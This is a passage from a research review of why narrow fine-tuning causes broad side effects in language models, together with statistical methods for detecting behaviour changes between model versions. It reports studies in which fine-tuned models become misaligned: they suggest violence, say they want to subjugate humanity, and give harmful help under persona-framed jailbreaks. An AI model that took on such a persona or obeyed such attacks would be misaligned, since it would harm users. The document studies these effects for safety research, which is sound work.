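Awasthi and colleagues mistakenly drop the factor of one half in this derivation. This doesn't affect their theorem for non-linear models, which has the same form but with an unspecified constant in place of that factor. In the three-weight example, with (0, 1, 1) as the only other input, $\gamma^2$ is 1/2, $\|r_0\|$ is 1 and $\sigma^2$ is 2. The bound is therefore 1/8, which equals the actual spillover (half of 0.5 squared).

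The theorem shows why side effects may persist even when developers keep the weights close to their original values, as they often do to limit them. The bound already accounts for the smallest weight change that could fit the examples, and a smaller one would leave the target behaviour only partly learned. Side effects also depend on the direction of the change. In the three-weight example, the change that affects (0, 1, 1) has length 0.71, while the one that does not affect it has length 1. The proof even relies on the weights staying close to their original values, because this keeps the update in the original tangent directions.

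Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with linear models, two-layer networks and a model with a single attention layer. They trained each model on two populations of inputs, then changed the labels of a few examples from one population and measured how much the model's output changed on the other. With 32 examples, the mean squared change in the attention model's output was 0.006 when the populations shared none of their six main directions and 0.149 when they shared all six. Penalising movement away from the original weights made the weights move much less, but output on the other population still changed a lot when the two populations shared many directions.

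In another test, spillover grew as the second population moved farther from the first. The researchers moved it by spreading out its inputs, which typically made them larger, and larger inputs by themselves tend to produce larger changes in output. Distance evidently did not reduce spillover in this case, though it may still matter in others.

The theorem assumes squared loss and training that stays nearly linear. Awasthi and colleagues didn't test any language models, which train on a different loss. Their bound also weakens as the fine-tuning set grows, because $\gamma$ depends on the direction with the least effect on other inputs, and every new example can add directions.

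The spillover can be large even when the bound is weak. Suppose we add (1, 0, 0) to the training inputs in the three-weight example and require the output on it to stay the same. The weight change becomes (0, 0, 1), and the output on (0, 1, 1) rises by 1, twice as much as before. But the tangent space now contains the direction (1, 0, 0), which doesn't affect the output on (0, 1, 1), so $\gamma$ and the bound are both zero.

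### How learning one answer moves others

Spillover measures only the size of a change. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, work out its direction for the loss that language models use. After one small step on prompt $x_u$ with answer $y_u$, the log-probabilities of possible outputs for another prompt $x_o$ change by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,A(x_o)\,K(x_o,x_u)\,G(x_u,y_u).$$

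Here $G$ is the gap between the model's current probabilities and the training answer, and $K$ measures how similar the two prompts' gradients are. $A$ converts changes in raw scores into changes in log-probability. The method assumes that one example's relative influence on others stays fairly stable during training.

A network that learns to label one handwritten digit as a 4 also becomes more likely to label a similar-looking 9 as a 4. Ren and Sutherland found the same pattern in language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. Rephrasings of the correct answer became more likely at first, even though they weren't in the training data. They became less likely later, as the exact wording used in training took up more of the probability. Random strings of words became less likely throughout training.

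During fine-tuning, the model became steadily more likely to answer a question with the correct answer to a different training question. This may explain one kind of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts it learned for another. Training on one answer written by ChatGPT also strongly affected how likely the model was to produce others, even when their meanings were very different. Texts can evidently share features that affect the model but are unrelated to their subject.

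Preference training also pushes some answers down, which can make other answers less likely too. Suppose a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and one step of size 1 on the raw scores pushes down the third. The new probabilities are about 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The second word loses two fifths of its probability, although the step targeted only the third, and the most likely word gains. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and it is strongest when the rejected answer was unlikely to begin with.

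They saw this effect when they trained with DPO on answers the model hadn't written. Almost every answer they tracked became less likely, while the log-probability of the model's own top choices rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. They suggest this is why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

These results explain why a model gives a learned answer in the wrong context, but not why a model trained to write insecure code suggests violence, which appears nowhere in its fine-tuning data. For that to happen, the code and the violence must have had something in common in the model before fine-tuning.

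### Examples as evidence about a speaker

One possible link between the fine-tuning examples and the changed answers is the kind of person who would write both. A model that has learned to predict text by many different writers has to infer what kind of writer wrote a given text. The fine-tuning examples may then act as evidence about whose answers the model should give.

An idealised calculation shows how quickly such evidence could add up. Suppose a malicious speaker is ten times as likely as a careful one to supply insecure code without a warning, and that the odds against a malicious speaker start at a million to one. After $n$ independent examples,

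$$\text{odds of a malicious speaker}=10^{-6}\times10^{\,n},$$

so six examples make the two speakers equally likely. If the user asks for insecure code to teach a class, a careful speaker would supply it too. The ratio is then 1 rather than 10 and the odds never move, which fits the control experiment in which the same code caused no broad misalignment. Old bird names likewise point to a 19th-century writer. Gradient descent doesn't literally perform this calculation, so the numbers are only an illustration.

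#### The persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues looked for such speakers inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke the model's internal activations into 2.1 million features, each active on only a small share of text. They compared each feature's average activation on their 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and selected 1,000 candidates from those whose activation had increased. Then they added each candidate to the original model's activations to see which made its answers misaligned, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

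One of these features, called the toxic persona feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that ask a model to play a role. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

These interventions are much better evidence than a correlation, because they show how behaviour changes when the feature is changed. However, the team chose the features because they could steer misalignment, and "persona" is the team's interpretation of the texts that activate them. The results also don't fit a single evil character, because several of the ten features relate to sarcasm and different datasets activated different combinations. The toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, which a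 sarcasm feature could produce.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models the opposite way returned them nearly to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that models learn bad characters in pretraining and that fine-tuning only makes those characters more active.

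Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for giving wrong answers in subjects such as health and law, and it became broadly misaligned. Unlike a demonstration, a reward is only a number and doesn't show the model how a bad adviser writes, so the rest of the behaviour presumably came from the model itself. In their written reasoning, models trained this way sometimes mentioned taking on another persona, such as a "bad boy".

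If fine-tuning changes the model's character, then good examples on any subject should help change it back. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and gave it 35 training steps on correct health advice. Only 0.5% of its answers remained misaligned, compared with 0.1% after the same number of steps on secure code. But with longer training, the model corrected with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. The health advice apparently suppressed the misaligned character but left more of the habit of writing insecure code.

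#### Training on a character directly

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, compared training data that shows a bad character with data that is merely wrong. They had GPT-5 act as an evil assistant and answer 6,000 questions each on health, careers and car maintenance. They also made sycophantic and hallucinating versions of the answers. Then they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on either the evil answers or ordinary incorrect advice.

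Training on evil answers caused strong misalignment on other subjects, while training on incorrect advice caused almost none. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell after training on incorrect advice but hardly changed after training on evil answers, so lost knowledge can't explain the misalignment.

This supports the character explanation less than it appears to, because GPT-5's instructions called for malice in every answer. The models learned malice directly and only had to apply it to new subjects. It is harder to explain why data with no open malice has a similar effect, and the incorrect advice hardly had that effect here. Wang and colleagues found a large effect from incorrect advice in GPT-4o, so the choice of model or scoring method must matter a great deal.

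Su and colleagues also found that the learned character affects how a model responds to attacks. When they framed harmful requests to suit the evil character, the fine-tuned Llama model gave usable help 76% of the time, compared with 1% for the original model. An internal direction associated with evil behaviour was more active in the successful attacks, but they describe this evidence as correlational.

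### Behaviours that documents link together

It is hard to check which associations GPT-4o picked up in pretraining. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created their own associations and tested whether fine-tuning would bring them out. They wrote 1,000 documents about each of three fictitious characters, each with two unrelated behaviours. Ducky, for example, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. Quanquer is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity.

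They trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on these documents mixed with ordinary web text. Then they fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the two behaviours, such as the rubber-duck style.

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning ever brought out the other behaviour alone, but together they did in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and the character. A model fine-tuned only to show an interest in quantum mechanics began to say that it wanted to subjugate humanity. Because the experiment included controls for both stages, it is the clearest evidence that an association learned earlier can determine what a later fine-tuning set changes.

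The effect was also selective. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on a similar behaviour that the documents didn't describe, such as an interest in chemistry, the linked behaviour appeared in at most 10% of answers, compared with at least 49% after training on the behaviour they did describe. But the researchers may have partly taught this selectivity. For one character, who likes owls and acacia trees, they told the model writing the documents to state that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree.

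Hahm and colleagues then added documents about a new character who shared one behaviour with the original and also had a third behaviour. In Ducky's case, the new character discouraged friendships, as Ducky did, and recommended whisky. Fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style now made the model recommend whisky in 64% of answers, although no document mentioned both the style and whisky. For the other two characters, the figures were 71% and 100%.

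This doesn't fit a strict version of the character explanation well, because the rubber-duck style is evidence for Ducky, and Ducky doesn't recommend whisky. The model seems to have either learned links between behaviours that can form chains or merged the two characters into one.

The links also affected answers without further fine-tuning. When instructed to show one behaviour, the document-trained model showed the other in 45% to 56% of its answers. Each percentage comes from only ten questions per behaviour, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether the same links form in realistic pretraining data.

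### Confusion between contexts

Fine-tuning can have side effects without giving the model a bad character. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on answers that are right in one context but would be wrong in another. One dataset contains advice to keep and share research data, which is good scientific practice, and its test questions concern the personal data of mobile app users. Another dataset is about selecting farm animals by sex, and its test questions concern fairness between men and women.

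| Training data | Test questions | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting animals by sex | Gender equality | 0.6% to 3.4% | 29.2% to 51.1% |
| Sharing research data | Privacy | 0.2% to 2.4% | 11.9% to 31.2% |
| Dangerous acts by animals or soldiers | Physical safety, Qwen models | 6.3% to 6.9% | 17.0% to 18.3% |
| The same | Physical safety, Llama models | 20.9% to 25.8% | 27.2% to 31.4% |

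The damage was narrow enough that a developer who ran only a general test would have missed it. Misalignment never exceeded 2% on the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment.

Bakman and colleagues attribute the effect to how the models represent questions. They wrote test questions that resembled the training questions in wording and structure, and the original models represented the two sets very similarly. Fine-tuning shifted both sets of representations in similar directions. When the researchers applied the average shift for the training questions to the test questions in a model that had not been fine-tuned, the model gave more misaligned answers, so the shift can cause this behaviour. Similar wording explains only part of the effect. When the researchers rephrased the privacy test questions to differ as much as possible in wording from the original versions, the effect shrank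 but persisted.

They also tried to prevent the effect by subtracting the average representation of the test questions from that of the training questions during fine-tuning. Misalignment fell substantially in most cases, but the models also learned less. The loss on the training answers fell from 3.99 to 1.32 with the intervention, compared with 0.94 without it. Weaker training could therefore explain some of the drop in misalignment.

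The problem may be less common than it looks here, because the researchers designed each test around its training set. But they also found a milder version in existing data. They picked 391 examples from Dolly, a widely used instruction dataset. Each involves choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these examples gave more unfair answers about groups of people than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples. Here too, the researchers had written the test questions to match the training examples.

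### Where the explanations compete

The geometric explanation is compatible with both of the others because it doesn't depend on what the shared feature is. The third coordinate in the three-weight example could stand for a hostile speaker or a type of question, and the arithmetic would be the same. If a persona feature contributes to both insecure code and threats, their gradients will tend to overlap, which may be what Reddy and colleagues detected. Ren and Sutherland's equation describes the same process one step at a time.

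The character and context explanations compete, because the first attributes the changed answers to the kind of speaker the training examples imply, and the second to similarity between the questions. Character can't readily explain why Bakman and colleagues' models became unfair to women or men, since choosing a farm animal by sex reveals nothing bad about the speaker. Training on insecure code led to violent suggestions when models were asked how to make money quickly, which similar questions can't readily explain because that question looks nothing like a request for code.

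Bakman and colleagues also found that the internal directions for their three kinds of misalignment were almost perpendicular to one another, whereas earlier work on emergent misalignment had found that different datasets produced very similar directions.

The remedies also seem to differ. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, correct health advice almost removed the misalignment caused by insecure code, as one would expect if the problem was a general character. In Bakman and colleagues' privacy experiment, mixing in up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably help, but 50 good examples about privacy brought misalignment down to its original level. The comparison is loose, because Wang and colleagues corrected their model after the bad training, while Bakman and colleagues added the good examples during it.

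Both processes may contribute to the same side effect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that a model's representation of a test question before narrow fine-tuning predicts how aligned its answer will be afterwards. Fine-tuning also moved the representations of training and test questions in similar directions. This resembles context confusion, even though the training data was bad. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary chat, the misalignment appeared mainly on prompts that resembled code. The model seems to have learned both a bad character and the context in which to use it.

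An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by varying the implied speaker and the test questions independently. Researchers would train copies of one model on the same questions. Some copies would be trained on answers that suggest a bad speaker, and others on answers that show the same behaviour in a context where it is appropriate. The researchers would then test each copy on questions that the original model represents much like the training questions, and on questions that it represents very differently.

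| Test questions | Training answers suggest a bad speaker | Training answers are right for their context |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training questions | Both explanations lead us to expect a side effect | Only context confusion does |
| Unlike the training questions | Only the character explanation does | Neither does |

Published results show side effects in both cases where the explanations disagree, but those results come from different models and datasets, so we can't compare the strength of the two processes.

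Researchers could test the causes directly by suppressing the persona features during one training run and subtracting the question representations during another, as Bakman and colleagues did. They would need to stop both runs at the same training loss, so that neither model had simply learned less, and repeat them with several seeds. If suppressing the persona features removed the side effect only on dissimilar questions, and subtracting the question representations removed it only on similar ones, there would be two separate processes. If either intervention removed both effects, the two explanations would probably describe a single process.

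## Measuring the difference between two versions

Two versions of a model almost never get exactly the same score, even when the edit between them had no effect. Before attributing a behaviour shift to an edit, a developer has to know how large a shift random sampling of answers, the choice of prompts and seed variation could produce on their own.

### A comparison step by step

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the model trained on version 2 of a dataset flatters users more than the one trained on version 1. The developer should choose the prompts before reading any answers, since anyone who picks prompts afterwards can find a difference between almost any two models.

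The prompts should also leave room for scores to change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B only on 6,000 medical answers, some of them harmful, and measured how their behaviour changed on other subjects. When Qwen reasoned before answering, 97% of the reference model's answers scored 7, the maximum. Grading answers from 1 to 7 therefore gave little more information than sorting them into good and bad.

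Both models then answer every prompt several times with the same settings, preferably on the same machine. Kaplan's scores for a single unmodified model differed by up to 3 percentage points between servers.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, makes answers steadier but also changes the behaviour being tested. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against it for this reason. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so a habit that shows up in one answer in a hundred may disappear. Scores can also vary more between questions. A model with a 60% chance of getting one question right and a 40% chance on another may always get the first right and the second wrong at temperature zero.

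Next, a judge scores all the answers without knowing which version wrote them, using the same rubric throughout. The developer then compares the versions prompt by prompt. Let $d_i$ be the new model's mean score on prompt $i$ minus the old model's. With $n$ prompts, the estimated shift and its standard error are

$$\hat\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i,\qquad \text{SE}=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}},$$

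where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. The 95% interval is $\hat\Delta \pm 1.96\,\text{SE}$.

Pairing the answers like this helps because many of the same questions are hard for both models, and the subtraction removes that shared difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging several answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

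The developer can check the whole procedure by running it on two sets of answers from the same model, where the true difference is zero. Kaplan did this 40 times with questions about whether the model would seek more resources or power than it needed. The 95% interval excluded zero twice, the number expected by chance.

A model's behaviour may have changed even if the interval for the difference includes zero. Kaplan's test of harmful requests had only 35 questions and could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points, so a result of "no significant change" doesn't rule out smaller ones. Similarly, if a model gives no bad answers in 300 independent tries, its true rate of bad answers could still be as high as about 1%, because a model with that rate would give no bad answers in about one such test in twenty.

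### What an average hides

The next table shows two invented models tested on the same 1,000 questions.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 750 | 50 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 150 |

Both models have an accuracy of 80%. But the new one fails on 50 questions that the old one got right, and a customer who relied on those answers has a worse product. The negative flip rate measures this loss:

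$$\text{negative flip rate}=\frac{\text{questions the old model got right and the new one gets wrong}}{\text{all questions}}.$$

Here it is 5%. The change in accuracy is the rate of flips from wrong to right minus the negative flip rate (flips from right to wrong), so accuracy can stay the same even when many answers flip.

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, measured negative flips in BERT, a small language model of the previous generation, which they fine-tuned to classify text. In one test they changed nothing except the random seed. Across seven tasks, the negative flip rate averaged 4.31%, while average accuracy fell by only about half a point. On a task about recognising paraphrases, accuracy was exactly the same before and after, at 86.03%, but 4.17% of the answers went from right to wrong. On the task with the least data the rate was 11.43%. (Their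 text gives a maximum of 3.56% for a change of seed, but their own tables contain these higher figures.)

Xie and colleagues also replaced BERT with a larger version. On a task about duplicate questions, accuracy rose by 0.35 points, but 2.82% of answers flipped from right to wrong, about eight times the gain. When they instead trained five BERT models of the original size and took a majority vote, an average of only 1.90% of answers flipped from right to wrong. Many of the flips were probably on borderline questions that a different random seed could push either way.

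Negative flips are harder to interpret when a model samples its answers, because the same model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. If it answers correctly with probability $q$, this happens across two independent runs with probability $q(1-q)$. That is 9% for a question it gets right 90% of the time and 25% for one it gets right half the time. A developer should therefore compare the flip rate between versions with the flip rate between two runs of the old version, or sample each question enough times to see whether the model's success rate on it has changed.

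Averaging over several behaviours can also hide a change in one of them. In a preliminary experiment, Kaplan measured seven kinds of behaviour in a model trained on harmful medical advice. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise, but the score for turning down unneeded resources and power fell by about 18.

### How many answers does it take?

Suppose a bad behaviour appears in 1% of the old model's answers, and the developer wants to notice if it rises to 2%. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise, in a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. For rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent answers needed from each version is approximately

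$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

The squared term is about 7.85, the term in square brackets is 0.0295 and the denominator is 0.0001, so each version needs about 2,300 answers. Detecting a smaller rise takes more answers. Kaplan calculates that telling 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 answers per model, and notes that studies of open models often report rates of emergent misalignment below 1%.

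These figures assume independent answers, and repeated answers to one question are not independent. If each question has $m$ answers and the correlation between answers to the same question is $\rho$, then $n$ answers carry only as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take 2,320 answers to eight questions, or 290 answers each. With a correlation of only 0.1, they are worth about 78 independent answers, and no amount of further sampling would bring the figure above 80. Kaplan makes this criticism of the eight questions that Betley's team used to measure emergent misalignment, and argues that only the questions count as independent.

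This matters less if the developer cares only about those particular questions, as Wang points out in the paper on evaluation noise. A regression test that checks eight critical prompts can produce a precise result from many answers to each, but the developer can't infer much from it about the model's behaviour on other prompts.

Large benchmarks can have the same problem. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage roughly tripled the standard error, so DROP is about as precise as a test with a ninth as many independent questions.

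For an ordinary benchmark, where models are right much more often than 1% of the time, Miller gives a formula that separates the two sources of variation:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K+\sigma_B^2/K\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference to detect and $K$ is the number of answers per question. $\omega^2$ measures how much the true difference between the models varies from question to question, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each model's score varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. Increasing $K$ reduces only the last two terms.

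Suppose the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, and the two models' chances of success have a correlation of 0.5. Then $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are each 1/6 and $\omega^2$ is 1/12. To detect a difference of 3 points, the developer needs about 3,600 questions with one answer each, or about 1,000 with ten answers each. Even with unlimited answers per question, the developer needs about 730 questions. Miller's figure for this last case is 969, because he gives $\omega^2$ as 1/9 through an arithmetic slip.

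Asking more questions would help much more than using a better judge, at least for Kaplan's tests. When the same judge scored 600 answers twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Inconsistent judging caused only 2% to 16% of the variability in comparisons, and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness.

### Testing many behaviours at once

Side effects can appear anywhere, so a careful developer tests for many of them. If the developer tests 200 behaviours at the 5% level and nothing has changed, about 10 tests will still falsely indicate a change.

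Real changes can easily get lost among false alarms. Suppose five of the 200 behaviours really rose from 1% to 2%, and the developer collected 2,300 answers per version for each behaviour. The tests would detect about four of the five, but would also raise about ten false alarms.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. Each of the 200 tests then uses a 0.025% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across all of them to at most 5%. In the formula for rare behaviours, 1.96 becomes 3.66, and the number of answers needed per version rises from about 2,300 to about 6,000.

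Two other corrections lose less power. Holm's method sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/200, the next with 0.05/199 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never detects fewer differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of alarms that are false, so it tolerates a few false alarms when there are many real ones. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/200$, and counts the $k$ smallest as real. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that offers both methods and applies them to every comparison made, which stops users from correcting only for the comparisons they decide to report.

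A developer can also test in two stages. The first tests every behaviour at the 5% level, using 2,300 answers per version for each. The second tests only the behaviours flagged in the first, using 6,000 fresh answers per version and a 0.5% level. If nothing has changed, the expected number of false alarms is 10 after the first stage and 0.05 after the second, the same as with Bonferroni. A real rise from 1% to 2% has about a 76% chance of passing both stages. If few behaviours have really changed, the two stages need a little over a million answers in total, compared with 2.4 million for testing every behaviour at the Bonferroni level from the start.

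The second stage should use new prompts as well as new answers, because a behaviour that stands out among many is likely to look more extreme than it is. Kaplan's preliminary experiment found a fall of 18 points. A follow-up with newly written questions found a fall of 12, so the change was real, but the first estimate was probably too high.

### Why more prompts can't replace more training runs

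Every calculation so far treats the two trained models as fixed. That is enough for a developer who only wants to know whether the new model is safe to release, since users will get that particular model. But these calculations can't show that the edit to the data caused the difference, because retraining on identical data with a different seed would also have produced a different model.

Suppose seeds alone move a model's true score with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of at least $2\sqrt{2}$, or 2.8 points, no matter how precisely the developer measures each model. If one run happened to turn out 2 points better than usual, every additional prompt measures the same lucky model. With $R$ runs per version, all answering the same $n$ prompts $K$ times each, the full standard error is

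$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{R}+\frac{\omega^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{nRK}}.$$

The number of prompts doesn't appear in the first term. The table shows the result in percentage points, assuming one answer per prompt, a seed standard deviation of 2 points and the benchmark from the earlier example.

| Prompts | One run per version | Five runs per version |
|---|---|---|
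| 1,000 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

Five training runs per version with 1,000 prompts give a much more precise estimate of the edit's effect than one run per version with 100,000. Using the same seed for both versions doesn't remove the random variation between runs, because adding or removing examples changes the order of the data and the contents of the training batches.

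It is also hard to estimate the seed variation from only a few runs. With two runs per version, the four scores can be split between the versions in six ways, and in two of them one version wins every comparison. Even if the edit had no effect, both new models would therefore beat both old ones, or the reverse, a third of the time. With four runs per version, the probability of such a complete separation is about 3%, so four is the minimum for a significant result at the 5% level without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. Few developers can afford eight training runs on a large mixture to check one edit.

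### Seed variation in current models

Several groups have recently measured seed variation, mostly by fine-tuning a finished model on one dataset alone.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports the largest effect from changing only the seed. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with LoRA on 59,107 reasoning examples, mainly in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a Greek benchmark, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The gap between the best and worst run was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe they had tested. They write that this variation invalidated five conclusions they had already drawn.

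They estimate that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 runs per version. An effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. But three runs give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points. At those extremes, detecting the 6.3-point effect would take about 3 or about 400 runs per version.

A standard deviation may also describe these scores poorly, since two runs almost agree and the third is far below them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that training occasionally goes wrong. If this happened in one run out of three, about 44% of comparisons between two single runs would be between a good run and a bad one, and would show a false difference of nearly 8 points. The bad run was much worse at logic and left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so at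 least part of its lower score may have been due to format.

The same seeds hardly affected other behaviour. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their reasoning was typically between 132 and 152 words long. A developer who assumed from this that accuracy was equally stable would have been badly wrong, so seed variation needs to be estimated separately for each behaviour.

*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports much less variation. Three models scored 69.2%, 67.7% and 67.2% on trivia questions, a standard deviation of about one point. All three started from the same partly trained model and repeated only the last stage of training with different seeds, so training from the beginning might have produced a larger spread.

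Measures of safety and bias also vary between seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* tested small Llama and Mistral models fine-tuned on two harmless instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the data, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters complied with between 73% and 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. The test had 440 prompts, and random sampling of answers alone would typically spread five such scores over less than 5 percentage points, so the seed probably accounts for much of this gap.

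Fine-tuning still raised compliance well above the original model's level in every case. A developer with one run would therefore have correctly concluded that fine-tuning had done damage, but could easily have been wrong about which of two similar datasets did more.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested for human-like cognitive biases in models fine-tuned on the same instructions with three random seeds. The bias scores varied moderately between seeds, slightly more than MMLU scores did. Their averages over the seeds correlated strongly with the scores of the original fully fine-tuned model, although individual runs could differ from it.

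Kaplan's results were more stable. The scores of two Qwen models trained only on harmful medical advice, with different seeds, moved by 12.1 and 12.4 points on the questions about resources and power. But that is one pair of runs with a very strong intervention. A small edit to a large mixture has a much smaller effect, which is harder to distinguish from noise.

### When the benchmark or the judge changes the conclusion

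Even a precise comparison can depend on the choice of test. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with LoRA on one harmless dataset at a time. They then tested the resulting models on 1,840 unsafe requests from four benchmark sets.

After fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench, one of the four sets, but less safe on another, BeaverTails-Intent. The same judge scored both. Some of this disagreement may be chance, because the original model gave harmful answers only about 5% of the time, and at that rate a set of 500 prompts has a standard error of about one percentage point. But the two benchmarks also contain different requests, and the effects of fine-tuning vary between types of harm.

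Changing the judge can also reverse a trend. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored models trained on the Alpaca instruction dataset with two judges, one for harmful content and one for compliance with the request. As they trained the smallest Llama model for longer, its answers became less harmful by the first measure but more compliant by the second. Both results can be right, since a model can respond to a dangerous request with safe general information. Developers should therefore decide whether they want to measure refusal or harm before looking at the results.

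#### Do a judge's errors cancel?

Kaplan argues that a judge's errors matter little when the developer only wants to compare two versions, because the same errors affect both scores and cancel out. This is partly true. Suppose the judge wrongly flags a share $a$ of good answers and misses a share $b$ of bad ones. If the true rate of bad answers is $p$, the measured rate is

$$m=a+(1-a-b)\,p.$$

Subtracting one version's measured rate from the other's removes the first $a$, but the true difference is still multiplied by $(1-a-b)$, so every change looks smaller than it is. In a check on 200 questions, Kaplan's judge for medical advice flagged no harmless answers as harmful but caught only 77% of the harmful ones. With that judge, a true rise of 10 points would appear as 7.7 points.

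The cancellation also requires $a$ and $b$ to be the same for both versions, and fine-tuning can change them by changing the style of the answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that some of their models, after learning to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter, also answered harmful requests with a single letter. The judge often labelled these answers unsafe, even though a single letter gives no harmful help. Qwen-8B's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 35.8% after this training, and much of the rise may be due to the judge's errors.

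Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of answers alongside any safety score. They used perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns a text low probability. Reading a sample of answers from each version would probably have revealed the single letters faster.

#### The settings of the test

The settings used to generate a model's answers can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, the fine-tuned Llama models complied with more harmful requests on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. The Llama results varied so much between seeds that the ranges at the two temperatures overlapped, and a researcher with only one run might have found more compliance at zero.

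Kaplan found a much larger effect from whether a model reasons before it answers. The table shows how training on harmful medical advice changed Qwen3.5-9B's tendency to turn down unneeded resources and power, compared with training on only correct medical advice. The two columns come from the same trained models.

| Share of harmful answers in the training data | Change with reasoning on (points) | Change with reasoning off (points) |
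|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers looked the same as the one trained on correct advice, and the interval ruled out a change of more than about 3 points. With reasoning off, it was 30 points worse, so a few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the change. Because the training examples contained no reasoning, they may have mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also let the model's earlier safety training take effect.

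Companies often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so a developer who tests only the default setting may release a version with a large side effect that appears when a customer changes that setting. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning on and off. The evidence comes from only one small model trained on a narrow dataset, but rerunning existing prompts with reasoning off takes very little compute compared with another training run.

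## Finding changes that no existing test covers

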